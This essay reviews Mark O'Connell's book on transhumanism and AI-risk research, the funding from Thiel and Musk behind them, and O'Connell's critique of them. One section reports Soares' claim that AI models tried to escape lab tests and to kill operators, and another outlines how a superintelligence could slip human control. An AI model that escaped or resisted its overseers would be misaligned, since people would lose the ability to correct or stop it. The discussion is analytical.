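# Mark O'Connell on Silicon Valley money, AI-risk research and techno-utopianism

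## The book and the funding it describes

Mark O'Connell is an Irish writer whose book *To Be a Machine* (2017) reports on people who want to use technology to overcome death, and on researchers who fear that AI will end humanity. Technology fortunes paid for much of both groups' work. The donors who come up repeatedly are Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. O'Connell said in an interview for Trinity News' *Transhumanism* that he was drawn to the subject partly because it looked like an "extreme manifestation of capitalism". His account raises the question of how far the money explains the ideas, and who would gain if the projects worked.

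O'Connell, who lives in Dublin, came to the subject from literature. He studied English and philosophy at Trinity College Dublin, stayed for a PhD in English, and in 2013 published an academic monograph on the novelist John Banville, according to the publisher's biography in Herder's *Mark O'Connell*. He has no training in science, and told The Irish Times that he was a layman. He was apologetic even about calling himself a journalist, though he wrote for the New York Times Magazine and had a books column at Slate. In The Ringer's *Mark O’Connell’s Journey Among the Immortalists*, he said he probably should have taken a crash course in coding or formal logic before he began. His opinion carries a good deal of weight on what people told him and how they live, but no special weight on whether a given technology could work.

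O'Connell researched the book by visiting people. At Alcor, an organisation in Arizona that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, he toured the storage hall and learned that preserving a head cost $80,000 and a whole body $200,000. He rode in a coffin-shaped bus with Zoltan Istvan, who was running for US president in 2016 on a promise to conquer death, and spent time near Pittsburgh with "biohackers" with electronic devices under their skin. In Berkeley he interviewed Nate Soares, the new director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI-risk organisation.

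Several of the people with the most money are missing from these encounters. Thiel and Martine Rothblatt, a biotechnology executive who funds many transhumanist ventures, never answered O'Connell's approaches. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whom Google had hired as a director of engineering, did not want to talk. O'Connell told The Ringer that he had always been more interested in the less prominent people. That focus makes the portraits better, but he had to infer what the donors wanted from their money.

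The book won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize in 2018 (The Irish Times, *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'*). A year later it became the first non-fiction book to win the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature. It had already been shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford and Royal Society prizes.

Reviewers mostly enjoyed the book but wanted more argument. The philosopher John Gray found it engaging and at times very funny, but complained in *Dear Google, please solve death* (2017) that O'Connell never gives reasons for rejecting the transhumanists' attitudes. Scaruffi, in *Mark O'Connell* (2022), wanted more information and objected that O'Connell had not interviewed the sceptics. That objection is not quite fair, since one neuroscientist told O'Connell that a brain is less like a collection of data than like a shoal of fish. Istvan gave the book a good review on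 Amazon.

### Transhumanism and existential risk

Transhumanism is the movement holding that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley championed the word in the 1950s, and the present movement took shape in the late 1980s and gathered on the early internet. *Only Human*, a review of the book in The New Republic, divides its members' ambitions roughly in two. Some pursue radical life extension, the attempt to slow or reverse ageing so that people live far longer than anyone has yet. Others hope to leave the body behind through mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer.

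O'Connell often heard life-extension advocates talk about "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends lifespans faster than people age. If medicine added 1.2 years to average lifespan every calendar year, someone who lived through that year would use up one year and gain 1.2, so their remaining life expectancy would grow by 0.2 years. O'Connell told Vice that transhumanists dislike calling this immortality, since a bus could still kill you. They mean the end of ageing as a cause of death.

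An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, an extract from the book, O'Connell (2017) uses the term more narrowly to mean the annihilation of the species, which he contrasts with "mere catastrophes" such as climate change or nuclear war. His interviewees were worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. AI-risk research is work on how very capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one.

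In the usual story of AI disaster, the machine acts without malice. O'Connell retells an example from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. A powerful machine is told to eliminate cancer. It works out that cancer can arise in any creature whose cells divide abnormally, and follows its instruction literally by killing every such creature.

Hope and fear about AI share a premise, that machines will one day far surpass people, and the same person often feels both. Soares told O'Connell that he expected AI to kill him, but he also looked forward to running his mind on something other than "this quantity of meat". O'Connell met many such people and did not find the combination irrational. They reasoned that if humanity can avoid annihilation, uploading and abundance will follow. The hopeful view is techno-utopianism, the belief that technology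 can solve humanity's deepest problems and bring about a far better world.

The two fields also developed together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that by 2001 Bostrom was writing about existential risks as events that could cut off humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. He knew Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation that became MIRI, through the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. When Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, its researchers worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. They didn't turn to AI in earnest until the early 2010s. O'Connell therefore had good grounds for treating the subjects together, regardless of who funded them.

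### The money O'Connell describes

O'Connell told The Ringer that Thiel is "not a huge figure in my book", but that Thiel's money was "there, or thereabouts" in almost all the major technologies he looked into. "Thereabouts" could mean a donation, a stake in a company, or a grant to somebody who later set up on her own.

Laura Deming belongs to the last group. She enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at fourteen to study biology, and traced her interest in ageing to a grandmother who could no longer play with her. In 2011 she won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects outside university. She went on to run the Longevity Fund, which invests venture capital in companies working on ageing. Scaruffi writes that she managed the fund on Thiel's behalf. The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists*, another review, describes her only as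 one of its founders, which is the safer description. According to a speaker's biography published by SMU, a university in Dallas, Thiel had also funded the longevity research of Cynthia Kenyon, the San Francisco biologist with whom Deming had studied. Funding both women gave Thiel some influence, but it is a looser tie than owning the fund.

O'Connell considered Calico, Google's anti-ageing company, the most interesting thing happening in the field, but he could not get access. He called it "a closed shop" and wrote about it from the outside. The funding figure circulating at the time was $750 million, which The New Republic credited to Google's co-founder Larry Page personally. The money more likely came from Google, since Calico was a Google company, and the sum is best read as a press figure. Transhumanists saw Google as the company to ask, and in February 2014 a group of them stood outside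 its California headquarters with placards that read "Google, please, solve death".

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman who founded the 2045 Initiative, funded work on mind uploading, so not all the money was Californian. O'Connell also visited Randal Koene, whose San Francisco organisation, Carboncopies, works towards uploading. Koene's collaborators included Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur who founded the OS Fund.

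Some of the rich contributed publicity. Musk called AI "our greatest existential threat" and described its development as "summoning the demon". In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and tweeted his fear that humans were merely the "biological boot loader" for a digital successor. Thiel complained that people thought far too much about climate change and far too little about AI. O'Connell was struck that these warnings came from the people who personify the culture's reverence for machines.

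It is hard to say how much such remarks helped. In the scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) judges that the publicity around *Superintelligence*, including praise from Musk and Bill Gates, may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. But AI was also advancing quickly in those years and would have drawn attention anyway. There is one small piece of direct evidence that the endorsements were useful. When Oxford announced a large grant to Bostrom's institute in 2015, its press release, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015), mentioned that Musk and Gates had both endorsed his book.

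### The record to 2017

O'Connell's book is the source for the fellowship, Calico, Itskov, the public warnings and the general picture of Thiel as a funder of life extension. The sums below for MIRI, Aubrey de Grey's organisations, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI come from the recipients' own pages, press notices of the time and reports of a later court case.

Thiel's total support for MIRI is well documented, but the yearly amounts are not. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 and lists it as a past contributor, which means the foundation gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the start of Thiel's donations to sometime between 2004 and 2009. The organisation began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build a safe superintelligence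 itself, and only later moved to studying the dangers. Burden could not date the change exactly, so some of Thiel's gifts may have paid for an attempt to build superintelligence.

By Silicon Valley standards $1.6 million is very little, but it was significant in a field this small. Soares told O'Connell that fewer than ten people in the world were working full-time on AI safety, and that four of them were in MIRI's building. Rothblatt appears on the same donor list, with $25,000.

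By September 2006, Thiel had promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). De Grey, a British gerontologist who regards ageing as a disease to cure, had established the foundation. The biography at SMU confirms that Thiel also funded de Grey's later organisation, the SENS Research Foundation, but gives no amount.

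Musk's best-known gift went to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit on whose scientific advisory board he sat. In the institute's notice, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, Galef (2015) reports that Musk decided to donate $10 million for research aimed at keeping AI beneficial. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes Musk as saying he was "today committing $10M". The usual statement that Musk gave $10 million in 2015 treats this commitment as a payment.

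Most of Musk's donation was for technical research on AI, with the remainder for fields such as law, economics and ethics, according to CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk also advised. After an academic review of nearly 300 applicants, the institute awarded close to $7 million on 1 July 2015, part of which came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, rather than Musk. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that the awards covered 37 projects, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control. The largest award, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, and the other 36 averaged roughly $150,000 each. This was ordinary academic funding on a modest scale, but the field had received almost none before. Ough calls Musk's donation the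 first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI is the largest figure and the least reliable. The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, and the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015) lists nine backers, including Musk and Thiel, who had together committed the money. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, and did not say how much each backer had promised. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy*, citing tax filings, puts donations to the non-profit at only $133.2 million through 2021 and reports that one of the nine, YC Research, gave nothing. Musk donated $38 million, according to evidence from his later lawsuit against the company, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Sam Altman, his co-chair, had asked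 him in 2015 for $30 million over five years.

| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin, IT entrepreneur | University of Oxford, for the Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | A small part of a gift of more than £70 million | Long-range questions about humanity | Ough |
| Peter Thiel | Methuselah Foundation | 2006 | $3.5 million promised | Research on postponing ageing | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
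| Peter Thiel | SENS Research Foundation | No date given | No sum given | Longevity research | SMU |
| Thiel Foundation | MIRI | Began between 2004 and 2009 | $1,627,000 in total | Safe superintelligence, later AI-risk research | MIRI |
| Thiel Fellowship | Laura Deming | 2011 | $100,000 | Her own projects | O'Connell's book |
| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $10 million promised | Research on keeping AI beneficial | Galef |
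| Musk, Thiel and seven others | OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion promised | Non-profit AI development | Future of Life Institute |
| Google | Calico | By 2017 | $750 million reported | Anti-ageing company | The New Republic |

Every row in the table except Calico records a gift, and none of the charities listed could pay its donors a dividend. Calico is a company, and Deming's fund exists to earn money for its backers. OpenAI is harder to classify. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes Musk as "investing" his $38 million, but the money went to a non-profit and appears in the trial evidence as a donation. It is also doubtful whether OpenAI counts as AI-risk research, since it set out to build advanced AI and Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google's DeepMind.

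O'Connell tends not to distinguish gifts from investments. He told The Ringer that Thiel sees a way to make "massive amounts of money with all of these technologies" and also truly believes that they address the problems of the human condition. A profit motive is plausible where Thiel could own a share of a biotechnology company, but much less so for the $1.6 million given to a small research charity in Berkeley, unless the return was something other than money.

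## O'Connell's critique of the ideology, and the researchers' reply

O'Connell suspected that AI-risk research appealed to technology entrepreneurs partly because, besides money, it could offer them a leading part in the history of the species. His argument is roughly that people who hope AI will save humanity and people who fear it will end humanity agree that technologists decide the outcome. In his view, this belief is a larger version of Silicon Valley's existing claim that its products change the world. The belief also depends on seeing people as machines whose worth lies in how well they compute, which is how capitalism already inclines people to see themselves.

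O'Connell's critique is spread across his book and the interviews he gave while promoting it. The book contains the complaint about technologists' self-importance and the passages on machine metaphors. The comparison with Silicon Valley's sales talk and most of the political criticism come from the interviews.

### Technologists as saviours

The book's harshest passage follows Russell's story about a machine that cures cancer by killing everything that could get it. O'Connell writes that the whole idea of existential risk sometimes seemed to him "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control". At those moments, he thought programmers and entrepreneurs had persuaded themselves that the fate of the species lay in their hands, and that bad code would destroy everyone or good code would save them.

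In the next paragraph he takes much of this back. At other times he became convinced that he was the deluded one, and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right" to think that clever people were building something that would destroy us all. The idea seemed to him, if not quite plausible, then "mythologically right", because humans have always built ingenious devices and destroyed things. He had admitted he was a pessimist, and said that a machine apocalypse suited his temperament better than a machine paradise. The passage records a suspicion that came and went, and it would be a mistake to quote it as his verdict.

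O'Connell kept thinking about how closely the fear of AI matched the people who held it. Soares told him that without people like Soares's own colleagues, "the default path is surely doom". O'Connell later learned that a default path is the list of directories an operating system searches for a program. He thought this was exactly the sort of apocalypse, and the sort of redemption, that a computer programmer would imagine.

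O'Connell discussed the connection with the technology business in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk* (Gaffney, 2017), an episode of the User Experience podcast. He said that the story in which we are damned and the one in which we are saved both make technology the cause, so only programmers can save the world. He saw this as an extension of Silicon Valley's "techno-boosterism", the belief that this or that app can save the world.

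This was a fair description of MIRI when O'Connell visited. Soares told him he hoped that more awareness would make the AI field wake up, which leaves AI researchers to solve the problem. The description fits Soares less well now. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss an international agreement to freeze the race to superintelligence and monitor the chips that companies use to train AI. This plan relies on diplomats and legislators, and requires technologists to stop. Soares, by then MIRI's president, gave as a precedent the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

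The charge of heroism applies better to the heads of AI companies. Bateman reminded Soares that Altman had justified OpenAI by saying he did not trust Google with so much power, and that Musk, after years of warnings, had started his own AI company because, he said, somebody else would if he didn't. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly complains that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. Altman was presenting himself as more trustworthy than Google, which is much closer to a fantasy of heroism and control than anything Soares now proposes.

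### People as machines

O'Connell told Gaffney that transhumanism can take root only in people who already think of humans as machines. He attributed this view partly to transhumanists' work. Many are programmers and engineers, and in a Q&A for his publisher, Penguin Random House, he suggested that they over-identify with computers and so come to judge people by their efficiency. He kept hearing the slogan "optimized for intelligence", and by intelligence they tended to mean computational power. He told Literary Hub that people who measure human value this way end up accepting, or even embracing, their own obsolescence. Nearly everyone he met was a man, and he hesitantly wondered whether the wish to become pure reason was a specifically male delusion.

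In the book he supports this with a history of metaphors from a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman. As The New Atlantis recounts, Daugman observed that people tend to describe themselves in terms of the leading technology of their day. The theory of the four humours grew out of ancient water technology, people in the Renaissance pictured themselves as clockwork, and Freud's unconscious owes something to the steam engine. The computer is the latest such metaphor. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but a metaphor can come from the technology of the day and still be right, as when we call the heart a pump.

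Musk provided a new example soon after the book came out in the United States, when he launched a company called Neuralink. O'Connell described its "neural lace" to Gaffney as a mesh over the brain that would merge the brain with computers. By O'Connell's account, Musk expects AI to make people obsolete and thinks they can avoid this only by merging with it. O'Connell objected that this makes sense only if the value of thought is computation, a view he called "dangerously reductive".

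His inference is too quick. Someone could believe that love or art is what makes life worth living and still expect people who think far more slowly than machines to lose control of their lives. That worry is about power rather than worth, though Musk's plan may be a bad answer to it.

Mind uploading does depend on the machine view, because the mind would have to be a pattern that could run on something other than a brain. The Dublin Review of Books' review *Thinking Machines* (2017) quotes O'Connell on what he saw as a paradox, that uploaders believe the mind arises entirely from physical things and also that it can be separated from them. Literary Hub's reviewer, Gabrielle Bellot, did not accept that mapping a brain commits anyone to a split between mind and matter, and she has a point. A song can move from a CD to an MP3 file and remain entirely physical. It is doubtful that a mind is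 like a song in this respect, though, for another reason O'Connell gives, which is that brains constantly reorganise themselves in response to experience. It therefore isn't clear what the finished pattern would be.

O'Connell's better objection is about value, since one can grant that people are machines of some kind and still deny that computing is what makes them matter. He conceded to Literary Hub that refusing any likeness between people and machines is probably naive, given that the hand was the original tool. He also admitted to Penguin Random House that he never found a satisfying answer to what a human being is.

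### Capitalism

O'Connell ties his critique to capitalism most clearly in The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017). The interviewer raised Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into a paperclip factory and called it a nightmare of productivity. O'Connell answered that if people value themselves for what they can compute, "we're always going to lose to machines in the end". He said this was part of why he found the logic of capitalism disturbing, since it pushes toward replacing workers with machines. He said the idea was "running in the background" of the book rather than at the front of it.

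He was franker with Gaffney, calling himself "fairly staunchly anti-capitalist". He described walking through a huge supermarket in Texas and feeling that it was funnelling him along channels to get money and information out of him. Henderson's *The best books on Transhumanism* records O'Connell's shortest version of the critique, that transhumanism is a "funhouse mirror distortion of the way that things already are". On this view, businesses already treat people as sources of output and data, and transhumanists propose to raise the output.

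This describes a mood more than it makes an argument, and the history doesn't fit it very well. *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (McCray, 2017), a review, opens with John Desmond Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer who in 1929 proposed replacing human organs with machinery and preserving people's memories by joining them to electronics. O'Connell acknowledged the difficulty in Next Big Idea Club's *Would You Become a Computer If It Meant You Could Live Forever?*, where he called transhumanism "ideologically neutral" and mentioned its socialist and communist adherents. Yet he told The Millions that it was a basically libertarian philosophy.

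McCray offers a way to reconcile the two remarks. Bernal and Huxley imagined changes that could benefit society, while the Californians who took up the idea in the late 1980s focused it on the individual. Capitalism may explain the movement's individualism and why it flourished in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't explain the wish to become a machine, which a Marxist could share.

### The comparison with religion

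O'Connell also heard religious ideas in what people told him. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *To Be a Machine Quotes*, he describes the longing to transcend a sick and decaying body as something that used to belong to religion and has moved to technology. According to The Stinging Fly, he calls the result "magical rationalism". He drew a parallel for Gaffney with the ancient Gnostics, who believed that a lesser, evil god had made the flesh and that people should escape it to become pure spirit.

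When O'Connell met his interviewees, he was struck that they reasoned in steps he couldn't fault towards conclusions he thought insane. He told The Millions that for a while it tormented him that he lacked the training to rebut their arguments. Either he has missed an error or the conclusions are less insane than they sound, and knowing that the Gnostics, a religious movement, wanted something similar doesn't really help him decide which.

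O'Connell stops short of calling transhumanism a religion. He told Henderson that it has no formal worship or set dogma, though he thought it useful to compare the two. Transhumanists mostly dislike the comparison. O'Connell went to a conference on transhumanism and religion that hardly anybody attended, and heard that the movement regarded the subject as taboo. Those who would discuss it granted the resemblance but thought it crucial that technology might deliver what religion only promised. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books thought O'Connell was heavy-handed on the subject, and found little in common between transhumanism and religion beyond the promise of immortality and faith in something unproven.

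Later writers have applied the comparison to AI risk directly. An article for the Social Science Research Council compares AI-doom scenarios to the stages of apocalyptic prophecy: a corrupt present, a warning, a time of trials, and a climax in which humanity's survival is at stake. But almost any warning of an avertable disaster, such as a flood, has this structure. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defence of several movements concerned with humanity's long-term future, notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. It gladly accepts the religious label if working together for a better world counts as religion.

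### Soares, Bostrom and the argument from indifference

Soares fits O'Connell's portrait fairly well. He had left a well-paid job as a software engineer at Google, and he was shoeless when he met O'Connell in a bare office with a copy of *Superintelligence* on the desk. He said people would hand over all future scientific and technological progress to a superintelligence, which reminded O'Connell of an absent God returning as software.

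Bostrom fits less well, because he tells O'Connell in the book that he no longer has much connection with transhumanism and finds too much technology boosterism in it, which is close to O'Connell's own complaint. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a sympathiser with the movement calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treats the upheaval from a superintelligence as a threat to prevent rather than an opportunity.

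Still, Public Seminar (2026) notes that his original idea of existential risk included the loss of a transhuman future. Readers who don't care about such a future can drop that part and still worry about existential risk, because extinction is bad by nearly anyone's values.

The paperclip example in *Superintelligence* shows how an AI could cause human extinction without malice. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. More metal and energy always mean more paperclips, so it never has a reason to stop acquiring them, and it eventually converts the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories. People die because they live on the raw material. O'Connell himself puts the point well in his book when he writes that humans were not hostile to most of the species they wiped out, and that those species "simply weren't part of our design".

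Soares now makes the case with ants, which die when people build a skyscraper although nobody hates ants. It needs four premises:

- AI could become far more capable than people.
- It could end up with goals that nobody intended.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so it would compete with people for them.
- People could not take back control.

On unintended goals, Soares says that developers grow modern AI rather than craft it. They understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a model, but not what the adjusted numbers do. On control, he compares people facing a superintelligence with people in 1800 trying to predict how to fight a modern army. Bateman objected that humans rose to power with nobody cleverer watching them, whereas people will be watching AI with a finger on "the big red button". Soares granted that this improves the odds. But he said that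 developers can learn from a failed safety method only while the AI is too weak to escape, and that they won't get another chance after the first failure with an AI that can.

The premise about resources is strongest for an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and weaker for a task that a machine can finish. An AI with some unintended drives is also far from one that places no value on people. Soares himself said that nobody knows where the critical thresholds of ability lie for machines, or whether there are any.

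None of the four premises involves heroic programmers, though, or requires people to be machines. If anything, fear of extinction conflicts with the idea that computing power is all that matters, since on that view a superintelligence that replaced us would be an improvement. Yudkowsky once held something like that view. In 1998, according to Arc, he declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass people, and that if it came down to "Us or Them" he was with Them. He later decided that a superintelligence would kill everyone by default, and began warning people about the danger. Soares now says that humanity consists of a lot of people's little sisters and a lot of people's kids. O'Connell has little reason to object to that, since he wrote that he never loved his wife and son more than when he thought of them as mammals.

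### Where the belief came from

O'Connell's critique helps explain why programmers might find the danger of AI so absorbing, but it can't show that the danger is unreal, because people sometimes arrive at true beliefs for vain reasons. He seems to have known this. He told Next Big Idea Club that everybody's vision of the apocalypse follows their ideology, including his own, in which capitalism destroys us through climate change. He called this a left-wing apocalypse, entirely consistent with his other views. That consistency is no reason to doubt climate change, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on the politics of the people who worry about it, and AI risk should also be judged on the evidence.

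The origins of a belief do affect how much weight to give the testimony of people who hold it. O'Connell asked whether everyone should be worried if men as clever as Thiel and Hawking were. If such people would have believed AI was enormously important whatever the evidence, their saying so gives others little extra reason to believe it. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes AI researchers' long record of bold predictions partly to vague core assumptions and partly to opportunism. Soares answered the charge of hype by saying that MIRI was giving its warnings before many of today's AI companies existed. He also cited surveys in which, as he remembered it, 49% of the field put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%.

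The point about timing is a good reply to the claim that the fear began as marketing, but it doesn't answer the charge that the fear has transhumanist origins, which are older still. In a University of Antwerp working paper on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), Gleiberman argues that the focus on safety was itself a strategy, which inverted transhumanist optimism while its advocates kept promoting the same technologies. Some AI-risk researchers do want superintelligence built eventually, but a strategy for promoting a technology would not normally include asking governments to halt it.

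The origins of the fear are more useful for explaining which problems get attention. Soares told O'Connell that AI safety was "dramatically underserved" compared with climate change. O'Connell told Vice that climate change still frightened him more, and that the AI problem that kept him awake was whether his son would find a job. McCray went further, suggesting that a cynic might call the enterprise of existential-risk institutes "a self-licking ice cream cone".

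The subject also makes a good story for journalists. Russell complained to O'Connell that they sensationalised it, and O'Connell retorted in the book that it is difficult to overplay the destruction of the entire human race. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already influences policy, and cite remarks made in September 2023 by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Their point could hold even if the danger is real, because focusing on it can still draw attention away from other dangers that deserve more.

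### Evidence since 2017

In 2017, O'Connell had little to assess except thought experiments. By 2025, Soares could also cite the behaviour of real models. He told Bateman that some had tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that some had tried to kill their operators when researchers fooled them into thinking they had the chance. But he said the models might have been playing a role rather than acting strategically, and that it wasn't clear how much to conclude from the results.

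If the models' attempts were genuine, the tests support the premise that AI can end up with goals nobody intended, but not the premise about control, because none of the attempts could succeed. If the models were only role-playing, the tests are weaker evidence about goals, though not quite reassuring, since a capable machine that role-played an escape would still have escaped. Neither reading shows that AI could cause extinction, which would take a far more capable machine than those tested.

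Soares bases his argument about control partly on how people have behaved. He said that about ten years earlier, people assured MIRI that nobody would let an AI onto the internet and that trained gatekeepers would check its output. But people put AIs on the internet as soon as they could. That is a good reason to distrust promises of caution, though it doesn't prove that people would be as careless with a superintelligence, because the models they connected were too weak to take over anything.

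## Who would benefit

O'Connell thinks the rich would gain most if the transhumanists succeeded and suffer least if civilisation collapsed. He says so more openly in interviews, newspaper columns and his second book than in *To Be a Machine*.

### Longer life and inequality

When Henderson asked whether people like Thiel would dominate a transhumanist future, O'Connell answered that he was "not explicit about it in the book" but leaned towards that view. He expected enhancement and radical life extension to make existing inequalities much worse, because these technologies would probably go to a Thiel or a Musk and "probably not you or me". He added that whether any of this would happen was "a big if".

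Inequality in lifespan could be worse than most kinds because its effects accumulate. A fortune that grows by 5% a year after inflation becomes about eleven times as large in fifty years. Heirs can keep a fortune growing too, but when its owner dies it is often divided and may be taxed, and somebody else takes charge of it. A founder who never aged could control a company indefinitely, and a dictator could do the same with a country.

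The usual reply is that new treatments start out expensive and then spread, as HIV drugs did. The combinations that made the infection survivable arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350, and tens of millions of people now take such drugs. But that took generic manufacturers who copied the drugs, campaigners who fought over patents, and foreign donors who paid for much of the treatment, and millions of people died in the meantime.

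The HIV case shows that a high starting price need not last, though it can't show what would happen with a treatment nobody has invented. A pill that costs little to manufacture might spread the same way, but a therapy that required repeated procedures in a specialist hospital might not. Kidney dialysis is still out of reach for many people in poor countries after more than half a century. Governments would still have a strong motive to pay for anything that kept their citizens healthy and working, since they already spend so much on the illnesses of old age. O'Connell is probably right about who would get life extension first, but it is much less clear that everyone else would go without.

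### De Grey's arithmetic

The Penguin Random House interviewer suggested that anyone who wants to lengthen human life should start with war, poverty and inadequate medical care. O'Connell replied that to people like de Grey this is "looking at it all wrong". They see death as a continuing catastrophe, and think that finding a cure sooner would prevent "thirty September 11ths a week".

That is O'Connell's paraphrase, and the number is wrong by de Grey's own estimate of about 100,000 deaths from ageing a day. The September 11 attacks killed 2,977 people, so de Grey's estimate equals about 34 such attacks a day, or 235 a week. O'Connell probably meant "day" when he said "week".

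Thirty a week would be about 4.6 million deaths a year, close to the number of children under five who die each year, mostly from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Ageing kills more than seven times as many people, which is de Grey's point. But a donor can't judge how much good a donation would do from the size of the problem alone. Health workers know how to protect a child from malaria, whereas nobody knows how to stop ageing. A gift with a one-in-a-million chance of bringing a complete cure for ageing forward by a day would postpone a tenth of a death on average.

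De Grey's sum also depends on everyone eventually getting the cure. If the cure and every stage of its spread came a day sooner, the number of deaths postponed would be 100,000 multiplied by the share of people who ever receive it. Slow spread would delay this benefit without reducing it, but permanently excluding people would reduce it. If only one person in ten ever got the treatment, 10,000 deaths would be postponed. De Grey therefore needs an answer to O'Connell's worry about inequality, even if he cares only about the number of lives.

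### People alive now and people not yet born

In the same interview, O'Connell also complained that transhumanists give people not yet born as much weight as people alive today. He said he found it hard to care as much about those who will be born in a hundred years, and strange to put them ahead of people "living and suffering now". He admitted that this might be "morally a bit dubious".

The complaint doesn't apply to de Grey, who wants to save people who are alive today. It applies better to those who worry about extinction because of the future it would cut off. Their argument begins with the claim that when people are born doesn't affect how much their suffering matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. The fact that the child had not been born when he left it would be a poor excuse. O'Connell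 needs a principle like this too, because climate change, which frightens him more than AI, will do much of its harm to people who don't exist yet.

Extinction is a harder case. The glass injures a real child, but extinction would prevent future children from existing, and it isn't obvious that someone who never exists has lost anything. If these lives do count as a loss, the number lost could be enormous, since humanity could last for millions of years. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can then seem more important than any suffering today. O'Connell's unease is most reasonable here. He could reject this reasoning and still care about the people who will be born anyway.

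But AI-risk research doesn't depend on that step. Soares expected AI to kill him, not just his descendants. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about existing people could think the research worthwhile if the probability is right and the research can lower it.

O'Connell also said that transhumanists treated climate change as "fairly well served" and so didn't worry about it much. This could be a sensible division of labour if other people really are working on the suffering that transhumanists neglect. Fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on AI safety when O'Connell met Soares, so the field could hardly have taken much help away from anyone.

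### Thiel's land in New Zealand

O'Connell's second book, *Notes from an Apocalypse* (2020), is about people preparing for civilisation to collapse. He points out that this expectation is nearly as old as civilisation, as The Paris Review's *How to Survive the End of the World* (2020) notes, and he focuses on who can afford to act on it. According to MPR News' review, *In 'Notes From An Apocalypse,' the end of the world* (2020), the disasters in the book separate the rich from the poor, rather than the virtuous from the vicious as the Christian apocalypse does. O'Connell visited a complex of luxury bunkers in South Dakota, where residents would have armed guards, and called it "a logical extension of the gated community".

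O'Connell also visited land that Thiel had bought beside Lake Wānaka, on New Zealand's South Island. The site covers 193 hectares (about 477 acres), according to the Otago Daily Times' *Lodge’s fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails*. Thiel paid $13.5 million for it, according to *Mark O'Connell: Notes From An Apocalypse*, an interview by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ. The government had granted Thiel citizenship in 2011, when he had spent only 12 days there but had agreed to invest in local technology companies.

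O'Connell connected the purchase with *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg that advises readers on how to adapt their finances as industrial society gives way to one based on information. He agreed with RNZ that Thiel was part of that vision. According to the Washington Independent Review of Books' *Notes from an Apocalypse*, he saw contempt for civil society and collective action in the billionaires' refuges, not just prudence. He supported this with Thiel's remark, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

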